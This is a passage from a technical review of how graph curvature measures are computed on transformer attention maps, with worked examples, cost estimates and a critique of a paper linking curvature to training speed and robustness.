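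**Dilution over a long context.** Each row of an attention matrix sums to one, so the average weight in a row of *T* tokens is 1/*T*. Hankemeier and Schilling show that the average influence of other positions within one layer falls at the same rate, even with queries and keys included. Their model forecasts traffic and has no causal mask, but the argument about row sums also applies to language models. The argument concerns averages, so a head may still focus on one distant token. Edge measures are better suited to detecting dilution than other kinds of loss, provided they depend on the size of the weights. A measure based only on ratios between weights would miss a decline that affects them all equally.

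**Collapse of representations.** Similarity between tokens depends on the value and output weights as well as on attention, so two models with identical attention graphs could differ in whether their representations collapse. Very even attention may be a warning sign, given what Súkeník and colleagues found in most heads, but it doesn't prove collapse. An edge measure is even less suited to the repeated-token problem, because the attention weights of the two texts converge along with their representations as the texts grow, so the graphs barely differ.

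## What happens when curvature is computed on attention?

To compute curvature on attention, researchers first turn the attention matrix into a graph, which they do in different ways. They have to decide whether edges have a direction, how to handle self-attention, whether to combine heads, which weak edges to keep, and how to convert attention into length. Some of these choices can reverse the ranking of the edges.

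A text of four tokens is enough to show this. The numbers are invented:

| Attending token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 7/16 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 3/8 |

Edge (4,3) runs from token 4 to token 3 and has an attention of 1/16.

### Building the graph

Most curvature formulas are for undirected graphs, but token *i*'s attention to token *j* usually differs from *j*'s attention to *i*. One solution is to merge the two weights. *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps* (2024) keeps the larger weight, while *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability* (2026) averages them and uses 1 minus the average as a distance. Both papers study how tokens form clusters, not curvature. Under a causal mask, one of the two weights is always zero, so the larger weight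 is the original and the average is half of it. After merging, though, an undirected formula can't distinguish the tokens that attend to *i* from those *i* attends to.

Farzam et al. work with models that have no causal mask. Their theory assumes that queries and keys share one set of weights, which they say makes attention symmetric. Sharing weights does make the raw scores symmetric, but softmax then divides each row by its own total, so the attention between two tokens generally still differs by direction.

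Kim and colleagues don't rescale the other weights after removing self-loops (edges from tokens to themselves), so a token that attends mostly to itself has weak outgoing edges. For Ollivier–Ricci curvature, one could instead keep self-attention and treat it as idleness, with a different value for each token.

*HalluZig* (2026) averages the heads in each layer, as Kim and colleagues do, while *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) keeps them separate, as Jalilifard and colleagues do. Kim and colleagues summarise the curvatures in each layer by five quantiles, which gives 160 numbers for a model with 32 layers. With 32 separate heads per layer, the same summary would give 5,120. Averaging produces less data but may hide a specialised head.

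*HalluZig* also discards weak edges, keeping only a top percentile of the weights in each layer. This leaves some edges missing from the graph, but it favours the beginning of the text, where each token has fewer others to attend to and gives each a larger share of its attention. If every token in a 1,000-token text spreads its attention evenly, the strongest 1% of edges are almost exactly the edges from the first 100 tokens.

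Graph transformers apply attention to data that already form a graph, so curvature can be computed on the existing edges. In *Probing Graph Neural Network Activation Patterns Through Graph Topology*, Tori, Bini and colleagues (2026) used each molecule's bonds as edges and compared balanced Forman curvature before and after reweighting them by the trained model's attention. On a dataset of peptides, the share of edges with negative curvature rose from 57% to 84%. They conclude that attention makes bottlenecks worse.

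The average curvature barely moved, however, from −0.68 to −0.70. The unweighted curvature is 0 for a bond between two chain atoms that have two neighbours each, so a slight change in weights may be enough to turn many edges negative. In a further test, removing strongly attended edges raised the loss by 0.112 when their curvature was negative and by 0.015 when it was positive. This shows that the model depends on the negatively curved bonds, but not that attention routed information badly, since cutting a chain-like molecule at a bridge separates its two halves in any case.

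### Turning attention into length

Strong attention should make two tokens close, so length must fall as attention rises. One common conversion is the negative logarithm, $w_{ij} = -\log a_{ij}$. With base 2, an attention weight of 1/2 becomes a length of 1, and 1/16 becomes 4. The lengths along a route add up to the negative logarithm of the product of its attention weights, so the shortest route has the largest product.

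The conversion from attention to length determines whether a detour can be shorter than the direct edge. In the example, the edge from token 3 to token 1 has a length of 4, while the detour through token 2 has a length of 2. With the distance from *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, which is 1 minus half the attention under a causal mask, these lengths become 31/32 and 3/2. Every edge then has a length between 1/2 and 1, so a detour can never be shorter than the direct edge.

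### Why the weights decide everything in full attention

Farzam et al. point out that an attention graph without a causal mask is always complete, so its curvature depends only on its weights. They describe the graph that would remain if the light edges were deleted as a tree when curvature is negative, a grid when it is near zero, and a complete graph when it is positive. They then argue that uneven weights make neighbourhoods less alike and increase the transport distance between them, and that the variance of the weights therefore determines the curvature.

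A simple case shows that variance is not enough. If every edge has length 1 and each token's distribution of mass is its row of the attention matrix, the Wasserstein distance is the share of mass that two rows do not have in common. Ollivier–Ricci curvature is then the overlap of the two rows:

$$\kappa(i,j) = \sum_k \min(a_{ik}, a_{jk}).$$

If all tokens spread their attention evenly, the variance is zero and every edge has curvature 1. If all tokens attend only to the first token, the variance is as high as possible, but the rows are still identical, so the curvature is again 1. If each token attends only to a different token, the variance is just as high, but the curvature is 0. Softmax can approach the last two cases but not reach them. This curvature depends on whether tokens attend to the same places, so a strong attention sink can raise both the curvature and the variance.

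### Ollivier–Ricci curvature under a causal mask

Edges in a causal attention graph run only from later tokens to earlier ones, so the distance in the other direction is infinite. This is a problem for curvature measures based on moving mass between neighbourhoods.

Wiesler describes an early directed definition by T. Yamada, which spreads mass over the nodes that each end of the edge points to. *Ollivier Ricci Curvature of Directed Hypergraphs* (2019) also says that the first directed definition used outgoing edges at both ends. This definition fails on edge (4,3) of the example. Leaving out self-attention, token 4 has 80% of its mass on token 1, while token 3 has only 11% there and the rest on token 2. The surplus would have to move forwards from token 1 to token 2, which is impossible, so the transport distance is infinite. *Geometric and spectral properties of directed graphs* (2019)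 avoids infinite distances by requiring a strongly connected graph, in which every node can reach every other, but a causal attention graph with more than one token is never strongly connected.

Tian, Wiesler and Weber (2026), in *Ollivier's Ricci Curvature on Complex-weighted Graphs*, define curvature so that it is always finite. For an edge from *i* to *j*, they spread one unit of mass over the nodes that point to *i* and another over the nodes that *j* points to. Mass can always travel from the first distribution to the second through *i* and *j*. If no node points to *i*, the first unit stays on *i*, and if *j* points to no other node, the second stays on *j*.

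If all edges have length 1, an edge's curvature lies between −2 and 1. Tian and colleagues prove that it can be positive only if the edge belongs to a directed cycle of three edges. A causal attention graph without self-loops has no directed cycles, so its curvature is never positive. In fact, it is always 0, because each token attends directly to all earlier ones. Every unit of mass can therefore travel along a single edge, and the transport distance is 1 however the mass is distributed.

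Attention therefore has to determine the edge lengths. Tian and colleagues derive their results for edges of equal weight and say that these extend to other weights. One possible extension uses the attention shares to set the mass and their negative logarithms as the lengths. Edge (2,1) then has the lowest curvature in the example, −8/9. Among the tokens that attend to token 2, token 3 holds most of the mass, and its shortest route to token 1 runs through this edge. This is close to the ordinary idea of a bottleneck, but nobody has yet shown that such values are informative about a language model. Tian and colleagues tested their measure by using it to look for communities in directed networks.

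### Directed Forman curvature

Kim and colleagues chose Forman curvature because Ollivier–Ricci curvature would require a transport problem for every edge, in every layer, at every step of a solution. The directed version comes from *Forman curvature for directed networks* (Sreejith, Jost and colleagues, 2016). For each edge, it counts only the edges that end where that edge starts and those that start where it ends. It ignores self-loops and any edge in the reverse direction. Sreejith and colleagues call this one possible choice and suggest that self-loops may be worth keeping in networks with a lot of feedback.

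With node weights of 1, the curvature of the edge from token *i* to token *j* is

$$F(i,j) = 2 - \sum_{k \to i} \sqrt{\frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ki}}} - \sum_{j \to m} \sqrt{\frac{w_{ij}}{w_{jm}}}, \qquad w_{ij} = -\log a_{ij}.$$

The first sum is over the later tokens *k* that attend to *i*, and the second is over the earlier tokens *m* that *j* attends to. Each adjoining edge lowers the curvature, and the effect is larger when that edge is short (strong attention) and the measured edge is long (weak attention). The base of the logarithm cancels out. Reversing all the arrows would only swap the two sums, so the curvature is the same whether edges point to the source of the information or to its recipient.

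For edge (4,3), no token attends to token 4, so the first sum is empty. Token 3 attends to token 2 over a length of 1, which subtracts √(4/1) = 2, and to token 1 over a length of 4, which subtracts √(4/4) = 1. The curvature is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1. The table compares the results for all six edges with those from the same formula using raw attention as the edge weight and from the extension of Tian and colleagues' measure.

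| Edge | Attention | Adjoining edges | Forman, −log weights | Forman, raw weights | Ollivier–Ricci |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4,3) | 1/16 | (3,2), (3,1) | −1 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| (4,2) | 1/16 | (2,1) | 0 | 1.65 | 0.75 |
| (3,2) | 1/2 | (4,3), (2,1) | 1/2 | −1.83 | 0 |
| (2,1) | 1/2 | (3,2), (4,2) | 1/2 | −1.83 | −0.89 |
| (3,1) | 1/16 | (4,3) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| (4,1) | 1/2 | none | 2 | 2 | 0 |

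Three edges with the same attention of 1/16 have directed Forman curvatures of −1, 0 and 1, so an edge's attention alone doesn't determine its curvature. The edge from the last token to the first has no adjoining edges, so its curvature is always 2, regardless of its attention. This edge is often one of the heaviest, because the first token tends to be an attention sink, but curvature gives no information about it.

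Removing self-loops is nearly unavoidable with this formula. The first token always attends to itself with a weight of exactly 1, so its self-loop has a length of 0, and the formula would divide by that length. Kim and colleagues avoid division by zero by setting a minimum length of 10⁻⁹, but keeping the self-loop would still give edge (4,1) a curvature of about −26,000 (with natural logarithms).

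Thresholding also works poorly with this formula because it removes weak edges, which score low. Dropping all edges with attention below 1/10 would leave three edges, with curvatures of 1, 1 and 2, and would remove (4,3), the edge with the lowest curvature.

### Raw weights reverse the meaning of a low value

Kim and colleagues explain that they do not use raw attention as the weight because the edges with the least attention would dominate the result. An edge with an attention of 10⁻⁶ would contribute a thousand times as much to the sums as an edge with an attention of 1, and softmax produces many such small values.

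With the negative logarithm, an edge with an attention of 1/2 contributes about 4.5 times as much as one with an attention of 10⁻⁶. But in a long text a token may have 900 edges with attention of about 10⁻⁶, and together these contribute about 200 times as much as the single edge of 1/2.

In the example, raw weights also reverse the ranking. The strong edges (3,2) and (2,1) drop to the bottom, while the weak edges (4,3) and (4,2) rise above zero. The two conversions correspond to different ideas of a bottleneck. With logarithms, a low value means that a connection is weak compared with its neighbors, whereas with raw weights it means that the connection is strong compared with them, so much of the traffic may depend on it.

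Jalilifard and colleagues calculate Forman curvature for each attention head, using raw attention as the edge weight and a token's summed outgoing attention as its node weight. They interpret a negative value as information concentrated on one edge, whereas Kim and colleagues look for relatively weak links. Low curvature where a model goes wrong would therefore mean different things in the two studies.

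### Length and position change the curvature

Suppose that all edges in a text of *T* tokens have the same length, so that no connection is stronger than any other. Each adjoining edge then subtracts exactly 1. There are *T* − *i* later tokens that attend to *i*, and *j* − 1 earlier tokens that *j* attends to, so

$$F(i,j) = 2 - (T-i) - (j-1) = 3 - T + i - j.$$

In a text of 1,000 tokens, an edge between adjacent tokens has a curvature of −996, and the edge from the last token to the first has a curvature of 2. The average over all edges in a text of *T* tokens is (10 − 2*T*)/3, which is about −63 for 100 tokens and −663 for 1,000. Curvature is lower in longer texts and on edges between closer tokens, even when the attention contains no pattern.

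The curvature of an edge also changes as the text grows, even though the attention on that edge stays the same. Edge (3,1) has a curvature of 2 when the text ends at token 3, and 1 after token 4 has attended to token 3. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate the curvature for each step of a solution using only the text up to the end of that step. Later text then can't change a step's values, but later steps are still calculated from longer texts and tend to have lower curvature. A classifier could use these values to tell how far into the solution a step comes.

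One correction is to subtract the value for equal weights. Another is to divide the total that the adjoining edges subtract by the number of those edges, which gives

$$\frac{2 - F(i,j)}{T - i + j - 1}.$$

This is the average of the square roots in the formula. It equals 1 when all lengths are equal and rises when the edge is weak compared with the edges around it. It is 1.5 for edge (4,3) and 2 for edge (4,2). By this standard, edge (4,2) is weaker, although edge (4,3) has the lower curvature. Edge (4,3) ranks lowest in the table partly because it has two adjoining edges, while edge (4,2) has one.

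Merging the two directions would remove the effect of position but not of length. In an undirected graph with equal weights, every edge has *T* − 2 adjoining edges at each end, so all edges have the same curvature, 6 − 2*T*.

### Detours have no effect

The formula can also be written as

$$F(i,j) = 2 - \sqrt{w_{ij}}\,(I_i + O_j),$$

where $I_i$ is the sum of $1/\sqrt{w}$ over all edges into *i*, and $O_j$ is the same sum over all edges out of *j*. The 499,500 curvatures in one layer of a 1,000-token text thus depend on the lengths of the edges themselves and on two sums for each token. Nothing else about the arrangement of the graph matters.

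A detour from token *i* to token *j* has to pass through the tokens between them. The formula for edge (*i*, *j*) includes only edges into *i* from later tokens and edges out of *j* to earlier tokens, so it leaves out every edge a detour could use.

In the example, if token 3's attention to token 2 drops from 1/2 to 1/16 and its self-attention rises to compensate, the detour from token 3 to token 1 becomes longer than the direct edge. The Forman curvature of edge (3,1) stays at 1, but its Ollivier–Ricci curvature, computed with the extension used above, rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

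This is a serious gap because a bottleneck is a place with few alternative routes. *Exact Expressions and Reduced Linear Programmes for the Ollivier Curvature in Graphs* (2019) notes that plain Forman curvature has a similar weakness in undirected graphs. The augmented version partly corrects it by counting triangles. Tian and colleagues mention an extension of directed Forman curvature that also includes larger structures, but Kim and colleagues use the plain directed version. Counting triangles would not help in a full attention graph, where every three tokens form one, so a useful correction would have to weigh the triangles.

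### Each graph covers only one layer

The curvature of edge (4,3) depends on edge (3,2) in the same layer, even though information cannot pass from token 2 through token 3 to token 4 within a single layer. All tokens update at the same time, so token 4 receives token 3's representation from before the layer, which does not include what token 3 takes from token 2 in that layer. The two-step route needs one edge from this layer and one from the next, where the attention may be entirely different.

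The same objection applies to the detours above and to any Ollivier–Ricci curvature computed within one layer. Single-layer curvature describes the attention pattern in that layer, but it can't show that information had to pass through a particular edge to reach the output.

The alternative is to unroll the graph over layers, as Abnar and Zuidema do, with a node for each token at each layer and edges for both attention and the residual connection. Every path from the output to the input then uses exactly one edge per layer.

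Abnar and Zuidema calculate two quantities on this graph. One of them, attention rollout, is a path sum of the kind Barbero and colleagues use to bound influence. If two successive layers both had the example's attention weights, with half the weight going to the residual connection, the route from token 2 through token 3 to token 4 would contribute 1/4 × 1/32 = 1/128. All the routes from token 2 to token 4 would sum to about 0.053.

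Attention flow treats attention weights as edge capacities and finds the largest flow that can pass from one node to another. Each route can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge allows, and routes that share an edge must split its capacity. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest flow equals the smallest total capacity that must be cut to separate the two nodes. The maximum flow therefore measures a bottleneck across the whole graph, whereas curvature describes only the surroundings of one edge.

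Under a causal mask, both quantities are biased towards early tokens, because more tokens can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this bias before applying either quantity to models that generate text. The unrolled graph also leaves out much of the model. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) lists the value and output projections, the normalisation layers and the MLPs as missing, so the result may not match the information that actually moved.

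Directed Forman curvature would work on the unrolled graph with a small change. For an edge in one layer, the first sum would use attention from the layer above, and the second would use attention from the layer below. The number of terms would stay about the same. The first token's edge to its own previous representation always has weight 1 and therefore length 0, so it would need separate treatment.

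Kim and colleagues give their classifiers the curvature summaries of all layers at once, so a classifier could learn relations between layers. But the summaries are quantiles, which do not record which tokens an edge connects, so a classifier cannot reconstruct a route from them.

### The cost for 1,000 tokens

Directed Forman curvature needs two sums per token and then one short calculation per edge. For Ollivier–Ricci curvature, the size of each transport problem depends on how many tokens attend to *i* and how many tokens *j* attends to. In a causal graph, every possible movement of mass corresponds to a group of four tokens *k*, *i*, *j* and *m*, each attending to the next. We can therefore find the combined size of all the transport problems by counting these groups, before solving any of them.

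| Calculation for one layer | What one has to go through | Number for 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directed Forman curvature | Pairs of tokens | 5 × 10⁵ |
| All shortest distances | Groups of three tokens | 1.7 × 10⁸ |
| Directed Ollivier–Ricci curvature | Groups of four tokens | 4.1 × 10¹⁰ |

Calculating curvature for a model with 32 layers takes 32 times as much computation as for one layer, and calculating it separately for each of 32 heads per layer raises this to 1,024 times.

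*Ironing the Graphs* (2024) reports that finding the shortest distances usually takes the most computation when calculating Ollivier–Ricci curvature on large graphs, while the transport problems are relatively easy. For attention graphs, the transport problems probably take more computation than the distances. These graphs have few nodes and many edges, so one can calculate all distances once per layer, but there are half a million large transport problems to solve.

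Faster methods exist, but they suit other graphs better. *Neural Feature Geometry Evolves as Discrete Ricci Flow* (2025) describes an approximation that averages an upper and a lower bound, with a running time proportional to the highest degree instead of its cube. The bounds depend on degrees and shared neighbours in an unweighted graph, so they would give every edge of a full attention graph the same value. Micaletto (2026), in *The Min-Cut Formulation of Ollivier-Ricci Curvature*, calculates exact values without a distance matrix, with a median speed six times that of a standard method. He also found that faster approximations missed most of the edges with the most negative curvature. His method appears to rely on distances counted in whole edges, so it could speed up work on thresholded attention graphs but does not obviously extend to logarithmic lengths.

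Abnar and Zuidema report that the computation needed for rollout on the unrolled graph scales with the number of layers times the square of the number of tokens. For 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, that product is about 3 × 10⁷. Attention flow measures a bottleneck most directly but needs by far the most computation. They report that it scales with the square of the number of layers times the fourth power of the number of tokens, which is about 10¹⁵ in the same example.

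Kim and colleagues timed their method on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. A forward pass of the language model took 118 milliseconds on average. Retrieving the attention matrices and averaging the heads added 14.6 milliseconds, and calculating and summarising the curvature added 6.8 milliseconds.

Memory is a tighter limit than time. Fast implementations of attention never store the full matrices, but computing curvature requires them. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 heads and two bytes per weight, the matrices for 1,000 tokens take up about 2 GB. In Kim and colleagues' tests, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ran out of memory on texts longer than about 1,500 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, storing all the matrices at once would take about 20 terabytes. A monitor for long texts would have to process the matrices in parts and discard each part after use.

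## Is attention curvature linked to training speed and robustness?

In a NeurIPS 2024 workshop paper, Farzam et al. reported that transformers train faster when their attention graphs have lower Ollivier–Ricci curvature, and are more robust when the curvature is higher, meaning that they lose less accuracy on distorted inputs. They support the first link with a theorem and both with experiments on small models, but the proof fails at the step that introduces curvature, and the experiments don't separate curvature from other differences between models.

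### The argument about training speed

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that reduces the loss. If the gradient stays large compared with the remaining loss, the loss shrinks exponentially. This is guaranteed if the tangent kernel, a matrix describing how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, has no eigenvalue below some threshold. Farzam et al. write *p* for the probability that this guarantee holds.

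They calculate with a simplified transformer from *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024). It has one head per layer, and all *L* layers are identical, so the whole network multiplies its input by $(I + H \otimes A)^L$, where *A* is the attention matrix and *H* combines the value and output weights. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel is proportional to $(1 + \lambda_{\min}(A)\,\lambda_{\max}(H))^{2L-2}$, so it rises with $\lambda_{\min}(A)$, the smallest eigenvalue of the attention matrix.
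2. Therefore *p* also rises with $\lambda_{\min}(A)$, or at least does not fall.
3. If *k* is the lowest curvature of any edge, then $k \le 1 - \lambda_{\min}(A)$.
4. Therefore a higher *k* goes with a lower $\lambda_{\min}(A)$, and so with a lower *p*.

### Where the proof fails

Step 3 is correct, but step 4 does not follow from it. For step 3, Farzam et al. cite Bauer, Jost and Liu (2011), in *Ollivier-Ricci Curvature and the Spectrum of the Normalized Graph Laplace Operator*, who bound the eigenvalues at both ends. Apart from the one that is always zero, every eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian lies between *k* and 2 − *k*. The Laplacian here is *I* − *A*, so every eigenvalue of *A* other than 1 satisfies

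$$-(1-k) \le \lambda \le 1-k.$$

Positive curvature pushes the eigenvalues towards zero from both sides. If *k* is zero or negative, the bounds add nothing, because the eigenvalues of *A* lie between −1 and 1 anyway.

Farzam et al. also assume that $\lambda_{\min}(A)$ is negative. The upper bound, 1 − *k*, then adds no restriction, because *k* never exceeds 1 and the bound is therefore never negative. Only the lower bound restricts $\lambda_{\min}(A)$, and it rises with curvature. Under the paper's assumptions, the theorem of Bauer and colleagues therefore suggests the opposite of the paper's conclusion, that training is faster at higher curvature. The mistake seems to come from treating 1 − $\lambda_{\min}(A)$ as the smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, when it is the largest.

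A graph of two tokens shows both cases. Each token gives a share *a* of its attention to itself and the rest to the other token. The eigenvalues of the attention matrix are 1 and 2*a* − 1, and the curvature of the edge is 1 − |2*a* − 1|.

| Attention to itself | Smallest eigenvalue of *A* | Curvature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

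The smallest eigenvalue rises with curvature where the eigenvalue is negative, but falls as curvature rises where the eigenvalue is positive. The proof requires the second relation.

The paper also assumes that queries and keys share one set of weights, which rules out the negative case. The exponentiated scores then form a positive semi-definite matrix, and dividing each row by its total cannot produce a negative eigenvalue. So no attention matrix satisfies all the paper's assumptions.

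Dropping the assumption of a negative eigenvalue fixes the two-token case but not the general one. Suppose three tokens all spread their attention evenly. The lowest curvature is 1 and the smallest eigenvalue is 0. Now suppose two of them split their attention evenly between themselves, while the third attends only to itself. (Softmax can come arbitrarily close to this pattern.) The lowest curvature drops to 0, but the smallest eigenvalue is still 0. Lower curvature allows the smallest eigenvalue to be larger but doesn't make it larger, and a bound does not in general imply a correlation.

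The proof has two further weak points. It assumes that the matrix $I + H \otimes A$ and its derivatives with respect to the weights have the same eigenvectors, which means a training step can change the matrix's eigenvalues but not its eigenvectors. Farzam et al. concede that this is restrictive and argue that the conclusion may hold without it. They also never specify what varies at random in the probability *p*, so it is unclear what set of cases a correlation between *p* and curvature would be computed over.

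### The training experiments

The training experiments could still be right even though the proof is not. Computing curvature at every training step would take too long, so Farzam et al. adjusted the variance of the attention weights instead, on the view that uneven weights lower curvature. They added a penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \gamma\, h(\sigma_A^2),$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance of the attention weights, averaged over layers, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $h(x) = \exp(-ax+b)$ the penalty pushes the variance up, and with $h(x) = \log(ax+b)$ it pushes the variance down.

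They trained two models in this way. L-ViT is a vision transformer that treats image patches as tokens and has eight layers with one head each. It learned to classify handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, learned to classify film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb) and detect sarcastic headlines. In L-ViT, the loss fell faster with the penalty that raises variance. BERT-Tiny's loss also fell faster on average with this penalty, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

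The accuracies after training, in percent and averaged over 30 trials, fit this account poorly:

| Dataset | Training, variance pushed down | Training, variance pushed up | Test, variance pushed down | Test, variance pushed up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR10 | 70.4 | 61.3 | 60.9 | 55.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.3 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| MNIST | 98.1 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| SST-2 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
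| IMDb | 99.4 | 99.3 | 83.6 | 83.8 |
| Headlines | 96.5 | 96.7 | 91.5 | 91.0 |

With the penalty that supposedly speeds up training, the model scored 9 points lower on the CIFAR10 training data than with the other penalty. A possible explanation is that the plotted loss includes the penalty, which could fall quickly while the model learns little. Farzam et al. don't say whether the loss includes it. The table also has no model without a penalty, so even a real difference in speed could mean either that one penalty helps or that the other hurts.

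Farzam et al. conclude from the same figures that raising the variance improves generalisation, because it narrows the gap between training and test accuracy. On CIFAR10 the gap shrinks from 9.5 points to 5.6, but only because training accuracy falls further than test accuracy. Since both accuracies fall, I would call the resulting model worse.

The penalty also gives only imprecise control over curvature. On all three image datasets and two of the three text datasets, increasing the variance produced a second cluster of highly positive curvatures alongside the low ones. Any effect on training could come from either cluster, or from the variance itself.

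### The robustness comparisons

To test robustness, Farzam et al. compared two pairs of pre-trained models after fine-tuning each model for one pass through the data. They flipped, blurred and rotated the test images, swapped words in the test sentences, and measured how many points of accuracy each model lost. On MNIST, the vision transformer ViT lost 6.7 points, about 20% less than the 8.4 points its relative DeiT lost.

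| More robust model | Less robust model | Dataset | How much smaller the loss of accuracy was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT | DeiT | MNIST | 20% |
| ViT | DeiT | Fashion-MNIST | 14% |
| ViT | DeiT | CIFAR10 | 62% |
| ELECTRA-Small | BERT-Tiny | SST-2 | 17% |
| ELECTRA-Small | BERT-Tiny | IMDb | 49% |
| ELECTRA-Small | BERT-Tiny | Headlines | 23% |

In both pairs, the more robust model had the more positive curvatures in its last attention layer. It was also slower to forget a first task when trained on a second, although some language experiments showed no forgetting.

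The six datasets provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they involve only two pairs of models. If curvature were unrelated to robustness, it would still match the robustness ranking in both pairs one time in four. The models in each pair also differ in many other ways that could affect both curvature and robustness. ELECTRA-Small has twelve layers and BERT-Tiny has two, and they were pre-trained on different tasks. ViT and DeiT are closer in design but were trained differently.

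Two other experiments take the better approach of changing something within a single model. In one, Farzam et al. removed attention edges from trained models according to their curvature. L-ViT's performance dropped more when it lost low-curvature edges, while BERT-Tiny's dropped more when it lost high-curvature ones. They warn that the text sample was small. With only 16 sentences, one changed answer moves the accuracy by about 6 points.

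In the other experiment, they randomly masked attention edges during training. Masking between 20% and 50% of the edges often made the models more robust, and negative curvatures became rarer as the masking rate rose. This fits their claim, but random masking is a standard way to make networks robust and may work for reasons unrelated to curvature. They do not appear to have published a later study of attention curvature that would show whether it explains the added robustness.

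### Attention heads as random walks

A 2026 ICLR workshop paper by Khan offers a sounder way to connect curvature with what an attention head does. It treats each head as a Markov kernel, a table of probabilities for a random walk. A walker at token *i* moves to token *j* with probability $a_{ij}$. If the walker's starting position has distribution $\mu$, its position after one step has distribution $\mu A$.

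Ollivier proved that every pair of tokens has a curvature of at least *k* if and only if

$$W_1(\mu A, \nu A) \le (1-k)\, W_1(\mu, \nu)$$

for any two starting distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$. If *k* is positive, each step brings the two distributions closer together, and after many steps they become the same. With *k* = 0.5, ten steps shrink the distance between them by a factor of about 1,000.

*Modern aspects of Markov chains* (2025) also gives an equivalent form of the inequality that is closer to what happens in a transformer. Each token has a number, such as one entry of its value vector, which is replaced by the average of the tokens' numbers under that token's attention weights. If no two tokens' numbers differ by more than the distance between the tokens, the averages for any two tokens differ by at most (1 − *k*) times that distance. In the two-token graph with *a* = 0.6 and a curvature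 of 0.8, the values 0 and 1 become 0.4 and 0.6, so the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.2.

This also explains the bounds of Bauer and colleagues. Averaging multiplies an eigenvector of *A* by its eigenvalue, so no eigenvalue other than 1 can exceed 1 − *k* in absolute value. This bound allows eigenvalues of either sign, which the proof about training speed does not account for.

Khan measured contraction in GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium, two early OpenAI language models. He estimated the lower end of the curvature distribution, tested directly whether heads bring random distributions closer together, and tracked how clusters and loops among the tokens change from layer to layer. In both models, contraction increased with depth, loops became shorter-lived, and the coarse clusters persisted.

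Only the abstract of Khan's paper appears to be publicly available, and it gives no sizes for these effects. The method also limits what one can infer from them, because Ollivier's inequality needs a lower bound on curvature for every pair of tokens, and a low quantile leaves out the pairs with the lowest curvature. Random distributions can miss those pairs too, because they spread their mass over many tokens.

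Farzam et al. saw a similar trend in models without a causal mask. In ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset, curvatures were closer to the maximum of 1 in the last attention layer than in the first. That two groups found this trend with different methods makes it more credible that curvature rises with depth in small transformers.

Attention sinks could produce this trend by themselves. If every token gives 80% of its attention to the first token and all distances are equal, every curvature is at least 0.8. Such a head is strongly contractive in Ollivier's sense, even if the sink's value vector is so small that the head hardly mixes the tokens. To test Khan's finding, one would need to remove the sink and measure again.

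### Robustness or lost distinctions?

Farzam et al. interpret positive curvature as robustness based on a chain of correlations from *Comparing Three Notions of Discrete Ricci Curvature on Biological Networks* (Pouryahya, Mathews and Tannenbaum, 2017). Curvature correlates with entropy, and entropy correlates with robustness, so curvature should correlate with robustness. This inference can fail, since two correlations of 0.6 are compatible with a third of −0.28.

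Robustness in that literature means that a system returns quickly to its steady state after a disturbance, which is not always desirable. *Graph Curvature and the Robustness of Cancer Networks* (2015) applies the idea to tumours and notes that many normal protein networks seem to have lower entropy than their cancerous counterparts, which would make the cancerous networks more robust.

In an attention head's steady state, all tokens carry the same content. Contraction moves the tokens towards this state by shrinking the differences between them, whether those differences are noise or information. An image classifier may benefit if blur in one patch fades, but a language model that has to copy a number from the middle of a text needs the tokens of that number to stay distinct.

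Contraction does not guarantee full protection against noise. Each row of the attention matrix sums to one, so a disturbance that shifts all tokens by the same amount passes through a head at full strength. A disturbance can also change the attention weights themselves, and the curvature of the original graph does not limit that change.

Research on over-smoothing treats the same contraction as a fault. *Centered Self-Attention Layers* (2023) describes how the product of many attention matrices approaches a low-rank matrix, which leaves the tokens pointing in the same direction, and proposes making each row of attention weights sum to 0 instead of 1. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, describe a related problem in long texts, where attention becomes increasingly uniform and the tokens cluster too tightly. Uniform attention has the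 highest possible curvature, so treating high curvature as robustness would give the best score to a head that can no longer pick out anything in a long text.

Parts of the transformer outside the attention graph also affect how much the model's representations contract. The residual connection, for example, weakens the contraction. If half of each token's weight goes to its own previous representation, the factor 1 − *k* becomes 1 − *k*/2. With a curvature of 0.8, ten layers would then leave 0.6% of the original difference, compared with 0.00001% without the residual connection.

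The value and output weights, which the attention graph leaves out, can change whether tokens converge. In the simplified transformer of Dovonon and colleagues, if the eigenvalues of *H* are positive, the direction in which all tokens are alike grows fastest. If they lie between −1 and 0, the smallest eigenvalue of the attention matrix dominates instead, and the tokens need not converge. Farzam et al. assume positive eigenvalues, so their theorem concerns the case in which tokens grow alike.

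## Do hallucinated answers have lower attention curvature?

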